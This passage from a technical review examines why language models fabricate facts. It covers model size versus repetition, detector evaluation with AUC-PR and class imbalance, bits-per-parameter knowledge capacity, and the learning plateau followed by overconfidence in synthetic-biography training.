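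The model that got down to about 5% was the largest one, after the longest training (200 epochs). It used a great deal of computation, much of it on repetition. It was only about twice the compute-optimal size for its training run if every token counts, but 380 times too large if only unique tokens count. The ten-times figure is therefore not a general property of fact learning.

The Chinchilla rule describes training on fresh text, so it doesn't determine which count is right. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) proposes a compromise in which each repetition of a token is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. In its worked example the fraction is 75%, so even endless repetition is worth at most four times the unique data. At that value, the 1% set would never count as more than about 340 million tokens. The optimal size would then be at most 17 million parameters, and the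 largest model would be about 95 times too large.

More recent measurements suggest that repeated text loses value faster than a count of all tokens implies. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters on web text for up to 16 epochs and compared each run with runs of the same model on fresh data. A second epoch was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after about four or five epochs when a model had up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs when it had 300. With heavy repetition, some models ended with a higher loss than they would have had after a single epoch.

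Chai and Xiong found repetition nearly worthless after ten epochs, while Hron and colleagues found it essential up to 20. But Chai and Xiong measured the loss on held-out text, whereas misrecall concerns the training facts. On held-out triples, Hron and colleagues also found that long training eventually does harm, so the two studies agree where they measure something similar. The compute-optimal rule is meant to produce good predictions on new text, and memorizing the training data word for word helps little with that. It therefore isn't surprising that a model that has to memorize everything needs a different size. Hron and colleagues did not fit an optimal size for misrecall, which would be the more relevant comparison.

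Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) found separate evidence that factual knowledge favors larger models. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, they trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets to find the best size for different skills. Questions about factual knowledge favored more parameters than the standard optimum, and programming tasks favored more data. The difference remained when they compared training mixes with equal shares of relevant data. They suggest that facts are harder to compress than code. These results, from models trained on ordinary documents, support the direction of Hron and colleagues' claim but not a factor of ten. At the smallest budget, changing the mix of training data moved the optimal size for a given skill by almost 50%.

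### Training models to detect the false answers

Because even very large models kept fabricating, Hron and colleagues tested whether a *detector*, a model that judges whether an answer is false, could catch the remaining errors. To train the detectors, they had each language model generate five objects at temperature 1 for every subject and predicate in its training set. They labeled each answer automatically by looking it up in the graph, then used 90% of the labeled answers for training, 5% for tuning and 5% for testing.

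In the *sentence* task, the detector receives the whole triple and predicts whether the object is false. In the *token* task, it receives only the language model's internal representation of a single token and predicts whether that token is the first to make the object false. If the correct birthplace is New York and the model writes "New Orleans", "New" is acceptable and "Orleans" is the first false token. Predicting an error before the model had produced any of the object was less accurate.

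For each task, one kind of detector keeps the language model's weights fixed and trains only a new output layer, called a head. The other, called a full detector, starts from a copy of the language model and trains all the weights. Hron and colleagues meant the full detectors to show how well some other remedies could work at best. The token version approximates a model trained to say "I don't know", and the sentence version approximates a model that checks its own finished answers.

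The full detectors did better. The team describes this as a benefit of detector size, but both kinds contain the same network and differ in how many of its weights can change. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) compared seven models as detectors. The largest had 18 times as many parameters as the smallest, yet all seven scored within 2.3 percentage points of each other on the main measure. This suggests that a bigger detector is not automatically better, though the test used answers based on supplied documents, so the result may not hold for facts that a model recalls from memory.

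The detectors' accuracy rose with the size of the language model, but as Hron and colleagues point out, this is weak evidence of better detection. If a model fabricates 5% of the time, a detector that never raises an alarm is right 95% of the time. They therefore used AUC-PR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of the detector's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of the language model's false answers that it catches. A strict detector, which raises few alarms, tends to have high precision and low recall, while a lenient one tends to have low precision and high recall. The curve shows precision at every level of recall, and a perfect detector has an area of 1.

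By this measure, the sentence task worked better than the token task, although the token detectors might have done somewhat better with representations from an earlier layer. AUC-PR was lowest for the largest language models and highest for the smallest. Hron and colleagues conclude that the fabrications of larger, longer-trained models are harder to detect.

### Precision depends on how common fabrications are

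That conclusion relies on a claim that AUC-PR does not depend on the share of fabrications among the test answers. The claim is wrong. Let π be the share of answers that are false, TPR the share of false answers that the detector flags, and FPR the share of correct answers that it flags by mistake. Then

precision = TPR · π / (TPR · π + FPR · (1 − π)).

Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, derives an equivalent formula and uses it to predict how the whole curve moves when π changes. Suppose a detector catches 80% of false answers and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones. If 500 of 1,000 answers are false, it raises 400 correct alarms and 25 false alarms, so its precision is 94%. If only 50 of the 1,000 are false, it raises 40 correct alarms and about 48 false alarms, so its precision falls to 46%, even though it is just as good at telling false answers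 from correct ones.

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR) changes in the same way. The table's third column gives the AUC-PR of a hypothetical detector whose TPR is always the ninth root of its FPR. This detector ranks a random false answer above a random correct one 90% of the time, whatever the value of π.

| Share of answers that are false | Precision at 80% caught, 5% false alarms | AUC-PR of one fixed detector | AUC-PR of random guessing |
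|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| 5% | 46% | 0.70 | 0.05 |

The last column follows from the general rule, also stated in the text-mining study *CoCoScore*, that a random classifier's AUC-PR equals the share of positive cases. *CoCoScore* adjusts all its results to a fixed share of 10% before comparing datasets. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) warns that precision-recall curves from test sets with different class ratios are not comparable.

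In the experiments by Hron and colleagues, the larger models fabricated less, so their detectors faced fewer false answers. One would therefore expect the largest models to have the lowest precision-recall curves, as they did, even if every model's fabrications were equally easy to detect. The larger models' fabrications may still have been harder to detect, since the curves may have dropped more than the change in the fabrication rate π can explain. This can be checked from the published results. Given a model's fabrication rate, the formula converts any point on its precision-recall curve into a false-alarm rate, which one can then compare across models at the same recall. Hron and colleagues list the imbalance between their datasets as a limitation, but they relied on AUC-PR to deal with it.

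Each detector also trained on answers from its own language model, so the detectors for the best models had fewer false answers to learn from. Five thousand answers contain 2,500 false ones at a fabrication rate of 50%, but only 250 at a rate of 5%. A detector could do worse because it had seen fewer false answers, even if the errors were no harder to recognize.

AUC-PR is still useful even though it depends on π. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) argues that whether such a dependence is desirable depends on the purpose. Someone who has to check every alarm by hand cares about precision, and more than half of the alarms in the 5% example are false. In practice, then, alarms from a detector of the same quality still deserve less trust when fabrications become rare. However, the results don't establish that a larger model's fabrications are individually harder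 to recognize.

### Later evidence on detectability and size

Later studies have used measures that π does not affect, and their results seem to depend on whether the detector is an outside model or the language model's own confidence. *Variation in Verification* (2025) supports the idea that better models make errors that are harder to detect. It had models check written solutions from weaker and stronger models, and measured the share of wrong solutions that each checker rejected. In all three subject areas tested, this share fell substantially as the models producing the solutions got stronger. Weak models made more obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, which were easier to catch. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found the same in advanced mathematics, where three checkers identified errors by Claude Sonnet 4 more easily than errors by the stronger GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

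But these were mostly errors of reasoning. A wrong date of birth contains no contradiction to find, whether it comes from a weak model or a strong one. For factual questions, researchers more often use signals from the model that produced the answer, such as the probability it assigned to its own words. They usually report AUROC, the probability that a random false answer scores as more suspicious than a random correct one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

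Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, put 500 trivia questions to seven web-trained models. Four belong to the Pythia family, which makes the effect of size easier to isolate. Fabrications were rarer and easier to detect in the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters than in the one with 160 million. The share of correct answers rose from 9.6% to 43.8%, and the AUROC of a detector based on the model's confidence rose from 0.575 to 0.761. By contrast, the AUROC of detectors that read the internal activations peaked at 0.726 in the 1.4-billion model and was 0.660 in the largest.

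Other comparisons mostly show stable or improving detection:

- In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026), the best method's AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.67 between the Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters, although one simple confidence measure fell to chance level.
- *DRIFT* (2026) tested Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and found a stable AUROC on one set of questions and an improvement on another.
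- *SELFDOUBT* (2026) reports an increase from 0.77 for a 4-billion model to 0.84 for a 120-billion one, but these come from different developers, so size is not the only difference.
- *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) found that an internal signal of whether a model will recall a fact appears only above a certain size, and that its strength does not keep growing in proportion to size.

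Some later work still has the prevalence problem. *Consistency Is the Key* (2025) reports that its method works about equally well on three sizes of Microsoft's Phi-3 model, but it measures this with AUC-PR, whose chance level rises with the share of hallucinated answers. For the smallest model on one set of questions, the AUC-PR was 0.69, but 65% of the answers were hallucinated, so random guessing would have scored 0.65.

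Detection also depends on factors other than model size. Darshan, A and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, separated errors that a model repeats when asked again from errors that change each time. Methods that look for inconsistent answers did much worse on the repeated errors. The share of repeated errors ranged from 16% to 77% across the four models, so two models of similar size could have very different detection scores.

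The full detectors of Hron and colleagues fall between these two groups. They are separately trained checkers, but each starts as a copy of the language model it judges, so it begins with the same stored facts. A larger model has usually stored those facts better, which should help its copy recognize a false answer. Misrecall dropped at temperature 0 because many of the largest model's sampled errors occurred on prompts for which its most likely answer was correct. This suggests that the copy begins with facts it could use to recognize those errors.

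Xu and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect better detection from larger models. They consider random facts that a model has seen in full, where true claims are rare among the plausible ones. The model gives each claim a score, and a cutoff decides which claims to accept. If the scores carry at most R nats of information per fact, a cutoff that accepts a share α of the true claims must also accept at least

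exp(−(R + h(α)) / α)

of the false ones, where h(α) = −α ln α − (1 − α) ln(1 − α). With 3 nats per fact, accepting every true claim means accepting at least 5% of the false ones. For a birthday with 364 wrong dates, that is about 18 wrong dates. Accepting only 90% of the true claims lowers the minimum to 2.5%, so moving the cutoff helps, but only by rejecting facts that the model has seen.

With 6 nats per fact, the bound allows a model that accepts every true claim to accept as few as 0.25% of false ones. A larger model trained on the same data has room for more information about each fact, so the bound allows it to separate true claims from false ones more cleanly. The bound doesn't guarantee that training will use the room this way, but in the team's experiments with symbolic triples, larger models separated true triples from false ones more easily.

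## How many facts a model of a given size can hold

A model cannot recall a fact that its weights have no room to store. To tell whether lack of room explains the misrecalls in the knowledge-graph study, we need to know how much factual information a model can hold per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li measured this with synthetic biographies in the 2024 part of *Physics of Language Models*.

### Measuring knowledge in bits

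One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, so choosing one of K equally likely values takes log₂ K bits. In Allen-Zhu and Li's data, a birth date takes 16.0 bits (there are 12 × 28 × 200 possible dates), a birth city 7.6, a university 8.2, a major 6.6, an employer 8.0 and a pronoun 1. That makes about 47.6 bits per person. The city of work adds no bits because the employer determines it.

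To find out how much of this a trained model has stored, Allen-Zhu and Li add up its loss on the tokens of a person's attribute values. The stored information per person is

47.6 − (summed loss in nats) / ln 2.

The information a model has stored about a person is measured by how far its summed loss falls below that of a model that knows only which values are possible, converted from nats to bits. That baseline is 33 nats, so a model with a loss of 10 nats has stored about 33 bits, and one with zero loss has stored all 47.6. The total also includes a smaller term for names, because the model has to learn which of 160 million possible names occur. For a million people, this adds about 7 bits each. Dividing the total by the number of parameters gives the *bits per parameter*.

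This figure is a lower bound on the information in the weights, which can hold more if the model gives correct answers less probability than it could.

### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models based on GPT-2, with 1 million to 500 million parameters, on synthetic biographies of 10,000 to 10 million people. With 1,000 exposures per person, peak storage was at least 2 bits of knowledge per parameter regardless of the model's depth or width, and no model exceeded 2.3. When holding the whole dataset required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, models learned nearly all of it. With 100 exposures, peak storage dropped to about 1 bit per parameter.

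The 2-bit rate also held for invented ID strings of many lengths. It dropped slightly when another language model had rewritten the biographies, and when the training data had only one fixed biography per person. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits made almost no difference, but rounding them to 4 bits cut the rate to about 0.7 bits. The models could answer questions about what they had stored, although accuracy fell by a factor of 1.2 in models at the limit of their capacity.

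Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits of knowledge, more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain combined. The 14 billion figure extrapolates the measured rate to a model 14 times larger than any in the main experiments. The comparison with Wikipedia and textbooks is weaker, because it relies on their belief that those 20.5 billion words contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or under 0.7 bits per word.

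Other experiments give different rates. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random token sequences, which contain no patterns to learn, and enlarged the dataset until the total amount stored stopped rising. The models held about 3.5 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.8 with 32-bit weights. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same approach with random labels and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter. In both studies the total grew roughly in proportion to model size, but the number of bits per parameter depends on the data and the training. That matters for *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of closed models from the facts they know.

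*Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* measures capacity in facts instead of bits, as the size of the largest random set of facts that a model recalls with about 95% accuracy. It estimates that memorizing all of Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, would take about a trillion parameters with 100 epochs of training. However, its analysis shows recall improving up to about 1,000 epochs, as *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* points out, so a smaller model might be enough with longer training.

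### How weights can store facts

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, explain why the number of facts should grow with the number of weights. Give each subject x a random vector e_x of d numbers, and each possible answer a random vector u. Then build a matrix by adding one term for each fact, where f(x) is the correct answer for x:

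W = Σ u_f(x) · e_xᵀ.

The memory looks up a fact by multiplying W by e_x. The result is the correct answer's vector plus some interference from all the other facts, because random vectors are only nearly perpendicular. The memory then selects the answer whose vector best matches the result. Interference grows with the number of facts, until a wrong answer sometimes matches better than the right one. An overloaded memory still gives an answer, which may belong to a different subject.

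Nichani and colleagues prove that a matrix with d² weights can store about d² facts, up to logarithmic factors. Exactly perpendicular vectors would remove the interference but limit the matrix to d facts. The proof extends to a one-layer transformer, which can store the facts in either its attention weights or its feed-forward weights. This fits a finding by Allen-Zhu and Li, who removed all feed-forward layers and still got close to 2 bits per parameter at 1,000 exposures. At 100 exposures, removing those layers reduced the bits stored per parameter by a factor of more than 1.5. The proofs mostly show that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. However, *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) found that gradient descent can reach the optimal capacity in a one-layer transformer in some settings.

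*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* reports much better scaling. Its one-layer models were tuned extensively and trained on each fact up to 40,000 times. As the number of facts rose from 45 to 49,920, the width needed to recall all of them grew only logarithmically. But the embedding table also grew with the dataset, because every entity had its own trained embedding. Random facts cannot be compressed, so the embeddings presumably held much of the information. An ordinary language model has a fixed vocabulary, so its embedding table doesn't grow when the training data mention more people.

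### Facts that compete with other text

These rates come from models that trained on little besides the facts. Allen-Zhu and Li also mixed their useful biographies with junk biographies of 100 million other people, too many for any to appear often. The junk made up seven-eighths of the training tokens. The model still had 100 exposures to each person in the useful biographies, but it stored only one-twentieth as much about them as it did without the junk.

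More training recovered most of the lost capacity. With 300, 600 and 1,000 exposures, models trained with junk stored less than a model with 100 exposures and no junk, by factors of 3, 1.5 and 1.3. Junk about only 1,000 people, repeated many times, did no harm. Putting a special token in front of every useful biography reduced the capacity loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to putting "wikipedia.org" at the start of Wikipedia text. The junk probably slowed learning rather than using up capacity, since the models learned almost nothing about the people in it.

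Real web text can do more lasting damage to recall. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed it with synthetic biographies in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing about 320,000 people when their biographies made up 10% to 25% of the training tokens, and recall began to climb steadily only above 30%. For a model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million people, recall stayed near zero until biographies made up more than 30% of the tokens, and reached 80% when they made up 40%. At a fixed share of biographies, recall also jumped once the model passed a certain size.

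Longer training hardly helped. When biographies made up 20% of the tokens, the smaller model still recalled almost none of them after about 3,000 exposures per person, though it should have had enough capacity to store them. If each biography contains about 47 bits, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's data, 320,000 of them need 15 million bits, about a tenth of what 70 million parameters can hold at 2 bits each.

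Gu and colleagues explain this by how a model allocates its capacity. A bit of capacity used for a fact reduces the loss in proportion to how often the fact appears. A bit used for web text reduces the loss less as the model grows, because a larger model has already captured the most useful patterns. Web text is therefore the better use of the next bit until the model reaches a certain size, after which biographies are. Because all the people are equally common, their biographies all become worth storing at about the same model size. The theory predicts that the minimum share of biographies follows a power law in model size, and results from experiments with synthetic biographies and Wikipedia facts matched this prediction.

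It also suggests that leaving some people out of the training data at random would help the model remember more people in total, because the others would appear more often. This worked in their tests. Facts in ordinary web text differ widely in frequency, so they should pass the threshold at different model sizes rather than all at once.

### Did the testbeds run out of room?

The following estimates apply Allen-Zhu and Li's rate of 2 bits per parameter to the two main testbeds. They are not taken from any of the papers.

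In the synthetic biographies used by Zucchet and colleagues, the six attributes together have a no-knowledge loss of 40.7 nats, or about 59 bits per person. Their default model has 44 million parameters, not counting embeddings, so at 2 bits per parameter it could hold 88 million bits. That is enough for about 1.5 million people, or 1.3 million if we also count the information in their names. The default population of 64,000 would use about 4% of that capacity.

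The rate of 2 bits per parameter assumes 1,000 exposures to each fact, but the default run shows the model only about 2 million biographies. With 1.5 million people, each would appear 1.4 times on average. Giving each person 1,000 exposures would take about 730 times as many training steps, so in this testbed training time limits how many facts the model can learn long before its storage capacity does.

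For Hron and colleagues, the same rate gives the number of bits available for each triple:

| Parameters | 6.5 million triples | 65 million triples | 556 million triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.15 million | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 25 million | 7.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 113 million | 35 | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| 403 million | 124 | 12 | 1.4 |
| 1.61 billion | 495 | 50 | 5.8 |

We don't know how many bits a triple needs, but we can estimate an upper limit. A triple takes up about 13 tokens, and 13 tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 32,000 would need about 195 bits. Real triples need far fewer, because the markers are always the same and predicates and subjects recur.

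The smallest model therefore could not have stored most of the smallest dataset. The largest model had 495 bits per triple, or about 250 at the rate for 100 exposures, still above the ceiling, so a lack of capacity probably doesn't explain the 5% of false answers it gave after 200 epochs. On the full graph, even the largest model had only 5.8 bits per triple, enough to pick out one of about 55 equally likely objects. Capacity could well have limited recall there, but so could seeing each triple only once or twice.

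Sampling better explains most of the 5%. The drop to about 1.5% at temperature 0 suggests that the model's most likely answer was correct in around 70% of these cases, so the weights held those facts. The true share may be lower, since the rate at temperature 0 can understate how much the model failed to store.

Too few exposures or imperfect optimization could explain the rest. Misrecall fell with more epochs, and 200 epochs is few compared with the 40,000 exposures that *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* allowed for perfect recall. A 2022 study by Tirumala and colleagues also found that larger models memorize their training data faster. Faster learning, rather than extra capacity, could be why the 1.61-billion-parameter model did better than the 403-million-parameter one, which already had about 124 bits for each triple in the smallest dataset.

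### From missing bits to false answers

The capacity studies measure how much information a model has stored, not how often it gives false answers. Models can store the same measured amount in different ways and fabricate answers at very different rates. Suppose a model has to learn which of 100 equally common majors each person studied. This takes 6.6 bits per person, but the loss indicates that the model has stored only half of that. The table compares three models that fit this description.

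| What the model has learned | Average loss | False answers at temperature 1 | False answers at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact major of half the people and nothing about the rest | 2.3 nats | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Ten equally likely candidates for every person, one of them correct | 2.3 nats | 90% | 90% |
| The correct major for every person, but with only 10% probability and the rest spread evenly | 2.3 nats | 90% | 0% |

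The third model has enough space. Its most likely answer is always correct, so its weights contain all 6.6 bits, and the loss-based measure misses half of them. Either of the first two models could be full. The first spreads its probability over all the majors for unknown people, which makes them easy to recognize, so a rule that withholds uncertain answers would remove the fabrications. The rule would not help the second model, because its answers are equally uncertain for everyone.

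When some facts are more common than others, storing the common ones in full is close to the best strategy for lowering the loss. Nichani and colleagues show that if each fact has one of M equally likely answers, a model with B bits has an expected loss of at least

ln M × (share of questions about facts beyond the B / log₂ M most common ones).

A memory that stores the most common facts and ignores the rest comes within logarithmic factors of the best possible scaling. Its misrecalls would be mostly among rare facts. But if all facts are equally common, the first two models in the table have the same loss, so this argument is no reason to prefer the first.

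Partial storage has an advantage when a model has to judge claims. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, consider a model that gives every plausible claim a probability of being true, with a loss that penalizes low scores for facts and high scores for false claims. They assume that the facts are random and make up a tiny share of the plausible claims. With b bits of memory per fact, the best strategy is to give every fact the same high score, give that score to a fraction

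q = 2^(−b)

of the false claims as well, and give all other claims zero. Each additional bit per fact halves the share of false claims that the model accepts. Guo and Li credit a 1978 paper by Carter and colleagues with the same limit for filters, data structures that answer only yes or no and accept every true item.

With the 3.3 bits per person from the example, q is 10%, so the model would accept the correct major and about 10 of the 99 wrong ones, almost the same as in the second row of the table. The false claims and the facts all have the same score, so no confidence cutoff can remove the false claims without also removing the facts.

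Guo and Li tested this by training small transformers from scratch to recognize 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter and gave some false strings scores as high as the true ones. Guo and Li then trained *adapters*, small sets of extra weights added to an existing language model, on 10,000 book numbers or random IDs. The adapters showed a similar trade-off but stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trained parameter. But all these models were trained on claims labeled true or false, and ordinary next-token training has no such labels, so the theorem does not establish that a language model will divide its memory this way.

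A model may also store no individual facts at all. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) trained adapters on random sequences, and several adapters given the largest dataset memorized none of the sequences within 16,000 steps. They did learn the overall statistics. On one model with 500 million parameters, the information needed to encode a new random sequence fell from 1,068 bits to about 840. An ideal model with no knowledge of individual sequences would need 704 bits. The short training may partly explain the lack of memorization, and the study's measure does not count sequences that an adapter has only partly learned.

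Below the threshold, Gu and colleagues' models likewise recalled almost no biographies, even after training on each one many times. If such a model has learned which universities exist but not who attended which, it can name a real university for every person, but its answers will almost always be wrong.

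## When fabrication begins while a model learns biographies

The models that Zucchet and colleagues trained on synthetic biographies also went through a stage in which they had learned which universities exist but not who attended which. The researchers tested each model dozens of times during training, so they could see when this stage ended and how the model's predictions about unknown people changed at that point.

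Their main model is a transformer with 8 layers and 44 million parameters, and they repeated the basic experiment with models of 163 million and 400 million parameters. They used new wordings to test each model's knowledge of people in the training data. They used five random seeds for the main learning curves and, because the results varied little, one seed for everything else.

### Three phases of learning

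In the first, very short phase, the model learns the overall distribution of attribute values. It learns that a city follows "is a native of" and which cities are possible, and its loss falls to the no-knowledge baseline. In the second phase, the loss stays there for a while, with accuracy close to zero. In the third, the loss drops below the baseline as the model gradually learns which values belong to which person.

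The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people, which ranged from 4,000 to 256,000. A model therefore leaves the plateau after roughly the same number of exposures per person, regardless of population size. Zucchet and colleagues explain this statistically. A single biography doesn't show that a person's attributes are fixed, since the program could be drawing new ones each time. The model has to see several biographies of the same person to detect that the attributes stay the same, and this takes longer in a larger population.

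The three phases appeared at every model size, and with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They also appeared in a recurrent network, which passes information along the text without attention. The length of the plateau depended more on the data than on model size.

Other groups have since found similar stages. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reports that its models first learned to predict some attribute value and only later the correct one, and *Facts in Stats* (2025) makes a similar observation with simpler pairs of items. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) found the plateau in biography training regardless of how many rewordings there were of each person's biography. It attributes the delay to word frequency. Template words appear in many people's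 biographies, so the model learns what they predict long before it learns what any name predicts. During the plateau, the model's answers to prompts with the same template were more alike than at the end of training, which suggests that the answers depended mainly on the template.

### What changes during the plateau

The model's *attention* changes during the plateau, even though the loss barely does. Attention is the part of a transformer that determines how much information each position in the text takes from each earlier position. To complete "James Frida Zhu is a native of", the model must combine the three parts of the name, retrieve what the weights store about that person, and bring the birthplace to the position where the city is predicted. If attention at that position is mostly on the words "is a native of", the model can predict only a typical city. It also learns slowly, because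 little of the training signal reaches the name.

Zucchet and colleagues tested this explanation with an experiment they call *attention patching*. They trained a reference model and saved copies at several points. They then restarted training from the same initial weights, but replaced the new model's attention patterns with those a saved copy produced on the same text. The new model still had to learn all the facts itself. It learned without a plateau when the patterns came from a copy saved after the reference model's plateau. Patterns from later in the plateau generally worked better than earlier ones.

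The exception was at the very start, when patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model. At that stage, the reference model paid little attention to names when predicting an attribute, presumably because it was still learning which values go with which type of sentence. Attention to the name then rose throughout the plateau.

This experiment also shows that the statistical explanation is incomplete. The patched model's plateau disappeared without any extra biographies, so the number of biographies cannot be the only thing that holds learning back. The evidence about which circuit forms is weaker. It comes from observing where the model attends, and Zucchet and colleagues describe it as purely correlational.

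A follow-up paper, *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025), reproduced the plateau in a problem simple enough to analyze mathematically. The correct output depends on only one of T input tokens, and attention starts out spread evenly, so the relevant token gets just 1/T of it. The weights that turn this token into an answer therefore improve slowly at first. Once they are slightly useful, attention shifts toward the token. The weights then learn faster, which shifts attention further. The length of the plateau grows roughly in proportion to T. Small transformers behaved similarly, though the exact relationship was different.

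The first study proposed that the attention circuits form before the stored associations, but in the simplified problem a little of the association has to form first. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* likewise concludes that models accumulate partial knowledge during the plateau, before it affects their accuracy. The model therefore probably stores something about individuals during the plateau.

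### Overconfidence appears together with knowledge

Zucchet and colleagues tested the model for hallucinations on 16,000 people who never appeared in training. During the plateau, its loss on these people matched the no-knowledge baseline. Its predictions were calibrated but uninformative, as they were for people in the training data.

When the loss on known people began to fall, the loss on unseen people rose above the no-knowledge baseline. The model had started to favor particular values for people it had no information about. It was still less confident about unseen people than about known people, since the average probability of its most likely token was lower and its probabilities were more spread out.

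The model becomes overconfident at this point, but it was already giving false answers. Its sampled answers about unseen people stay at chance level throughout, while those about known people go from nearly all wrong to mostly correct. The total number of false answers therefore falls just as hallucination, in Zucchet and colleagues' sense, begins. However, someone who could see the model's probabilities could no longer rely on low confidence to identify every unsupported answer.

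The paper's main text describes hallucinations as emerging at the same time as knowledge, while the appendix places them shortly after the plateau. These accounts are compatible because the model acquires facts about individuals gradually once the plateau ends. After the first 2,000 steps, the tests in a default run were also about 500 steps apart, so a shorter delay between the emergence of knowledge and hallucinations could have gone unnoticed.

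Zucchet and colleagues call this experiment preliminary, and they used only one seed. The later studies of biography training support the claim that the phases exist, but they concern recall of facts from the training data, not confidence about unseen people. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) includes the figure with this result among 310 tasks in which AI agents try to reproduce published experiments. The tasks are meant for training and comparing agents, so the figure's inclusion is not evidence that the result replicates.

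The closest independent support comes from Hron and colleagues, whose knowledge-graph models fabricated more often on unseen triples after long training. A model that had been guessing common objects for these triples would do worse if it started to favor an object it had memorized for a similar subject. The same overconfidence could explain both results, although Hron and colleagues did not test this.

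### Why an unknown name still gets a confident answer

A transformer has no separate step that checks whether it has learned a name, unlike a database, which returns an error for a name it doesn't contain. The transformer turns any name into a list of numbers and uses them to compute a score for every possible next token. Before the model has learned to use names, every name leads to nearly the same scores. Once different names lead to different scores, a new name also gets its own scores, and some answers will score higher than others.

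New names also resemble old ones because Zucchet and colleagues build every name from the same lists. If the program picks evenly from them, a new person shares a surname with about 64 of the 64,000 people in the training data. About one new name in five shares two of its three parts, in the same positions, with the name of someone in the training data.

Suppose a known person's full name raises the score of the correct university to 9 points above the scores of the other 199. The softmax function then gives that university a probability of 98%. If a new name that shares two of the three parts gets two-thirds of this increase, or 6 points, the model gives the same university a probability of 67%, far above the 0.5% that the evidence justifies. A real network is more complicated, and Zucchet and colleagues do not determine which known people influence the predictions about an unseen one.

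Training does little to correct the problem because the population is fixed. After 500 steps, the program has drawn 64,000 biographies, and about 37% of the people have not yet appeared. A confident guess about somebody new would still raise the loss fairly often. After 2,500 steps, fewer than 1% have not appeared. From then on, almost every name in training has appeared before, and using it to make a confident prediction nearly always lowers the loss. The model can therefore be well calibrated on the training distribution, as the argument by Kalai and colleagues predicts, and badly calibrated on people outside it.

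The default population fills only about 4% of the model's estimated capacity, so a lack of storage space does not explain the overconfidence. Unlike the models that Guo and Li analyzed, the biography model was not limited by memory, but it had no examples of names it should treat as unknown. There is no obvious reason why more parameters would make up for the missing examples.

### Uneven frequency shortens the plateau

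In the default setup, each person is equally likely to appear, whereas real text mentions some people far more than others. Zucchet and colleagues imitated this with a power law, in which the probability that the person at rank i appears is proportional to i^(−α). At α = 0 everyone is equally likely to appear, and at α = 1 the second-ranked person appears half as often as the first.

For every population size, the plateau was shortest when α was between 0.6 and 0.8. The following table shows what these values mean for 64,000 people in a default run of about 2 million biographies, using rounded numbers calculated from the formula.

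| α | Biographies of the most common person | Biographies of the middle-ranked person | Biographies of the rarest person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 0.6 | 9,900 | 20 | 13 |
| 0.8 | 50,000 | 12 | 7 |
| 1 | 176,000 | 5 | 3 |

People who appear often in the data give the model enough repetition to learn how to use names, and it can then apply the same attention patterns to everyone else. If the data is too imbalanced, the plateau gets longer again, probably because the model overfits to the few people who appear most often.

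A short plateau does not guarantee that the model learns the most facts, because the rare people appear less often and the model learns them last. In one experiment with 128,000 people, the program chose each of 8,000 "celebrities" eight times as often as anyone else, which gave about 89 biographies per celebrity and 11 for each of the others. After 16,000 steps, the model was confident and correct about the celebrities but only around 50% accurate on the rest.

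The distribution that gives the lowest final loss therefore depends on how much of training the plateau would otherwise take up. A more imbalanced distribution helped when the population was large or training was short, while a more even one was better with few people or long training.

Changing the distribution during training can avoid much of this trade-off. Zucchet and colleagues first trained the model on a subset of the people and then on everyone equally, a schedule they call a warm-up. With 128,000 people, the model reached 94.92% accuracy. The best settings in this case used a long warm-up on many people, so the gain might have come simply from learning fewer of them. To check, the team trained another model on only 83,000 people. It reached 97.72% accuracy on those people, but this amounts to only 63.26% over the full population. The warm-up had therefore also helped the model learn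 people outside the initial subset.

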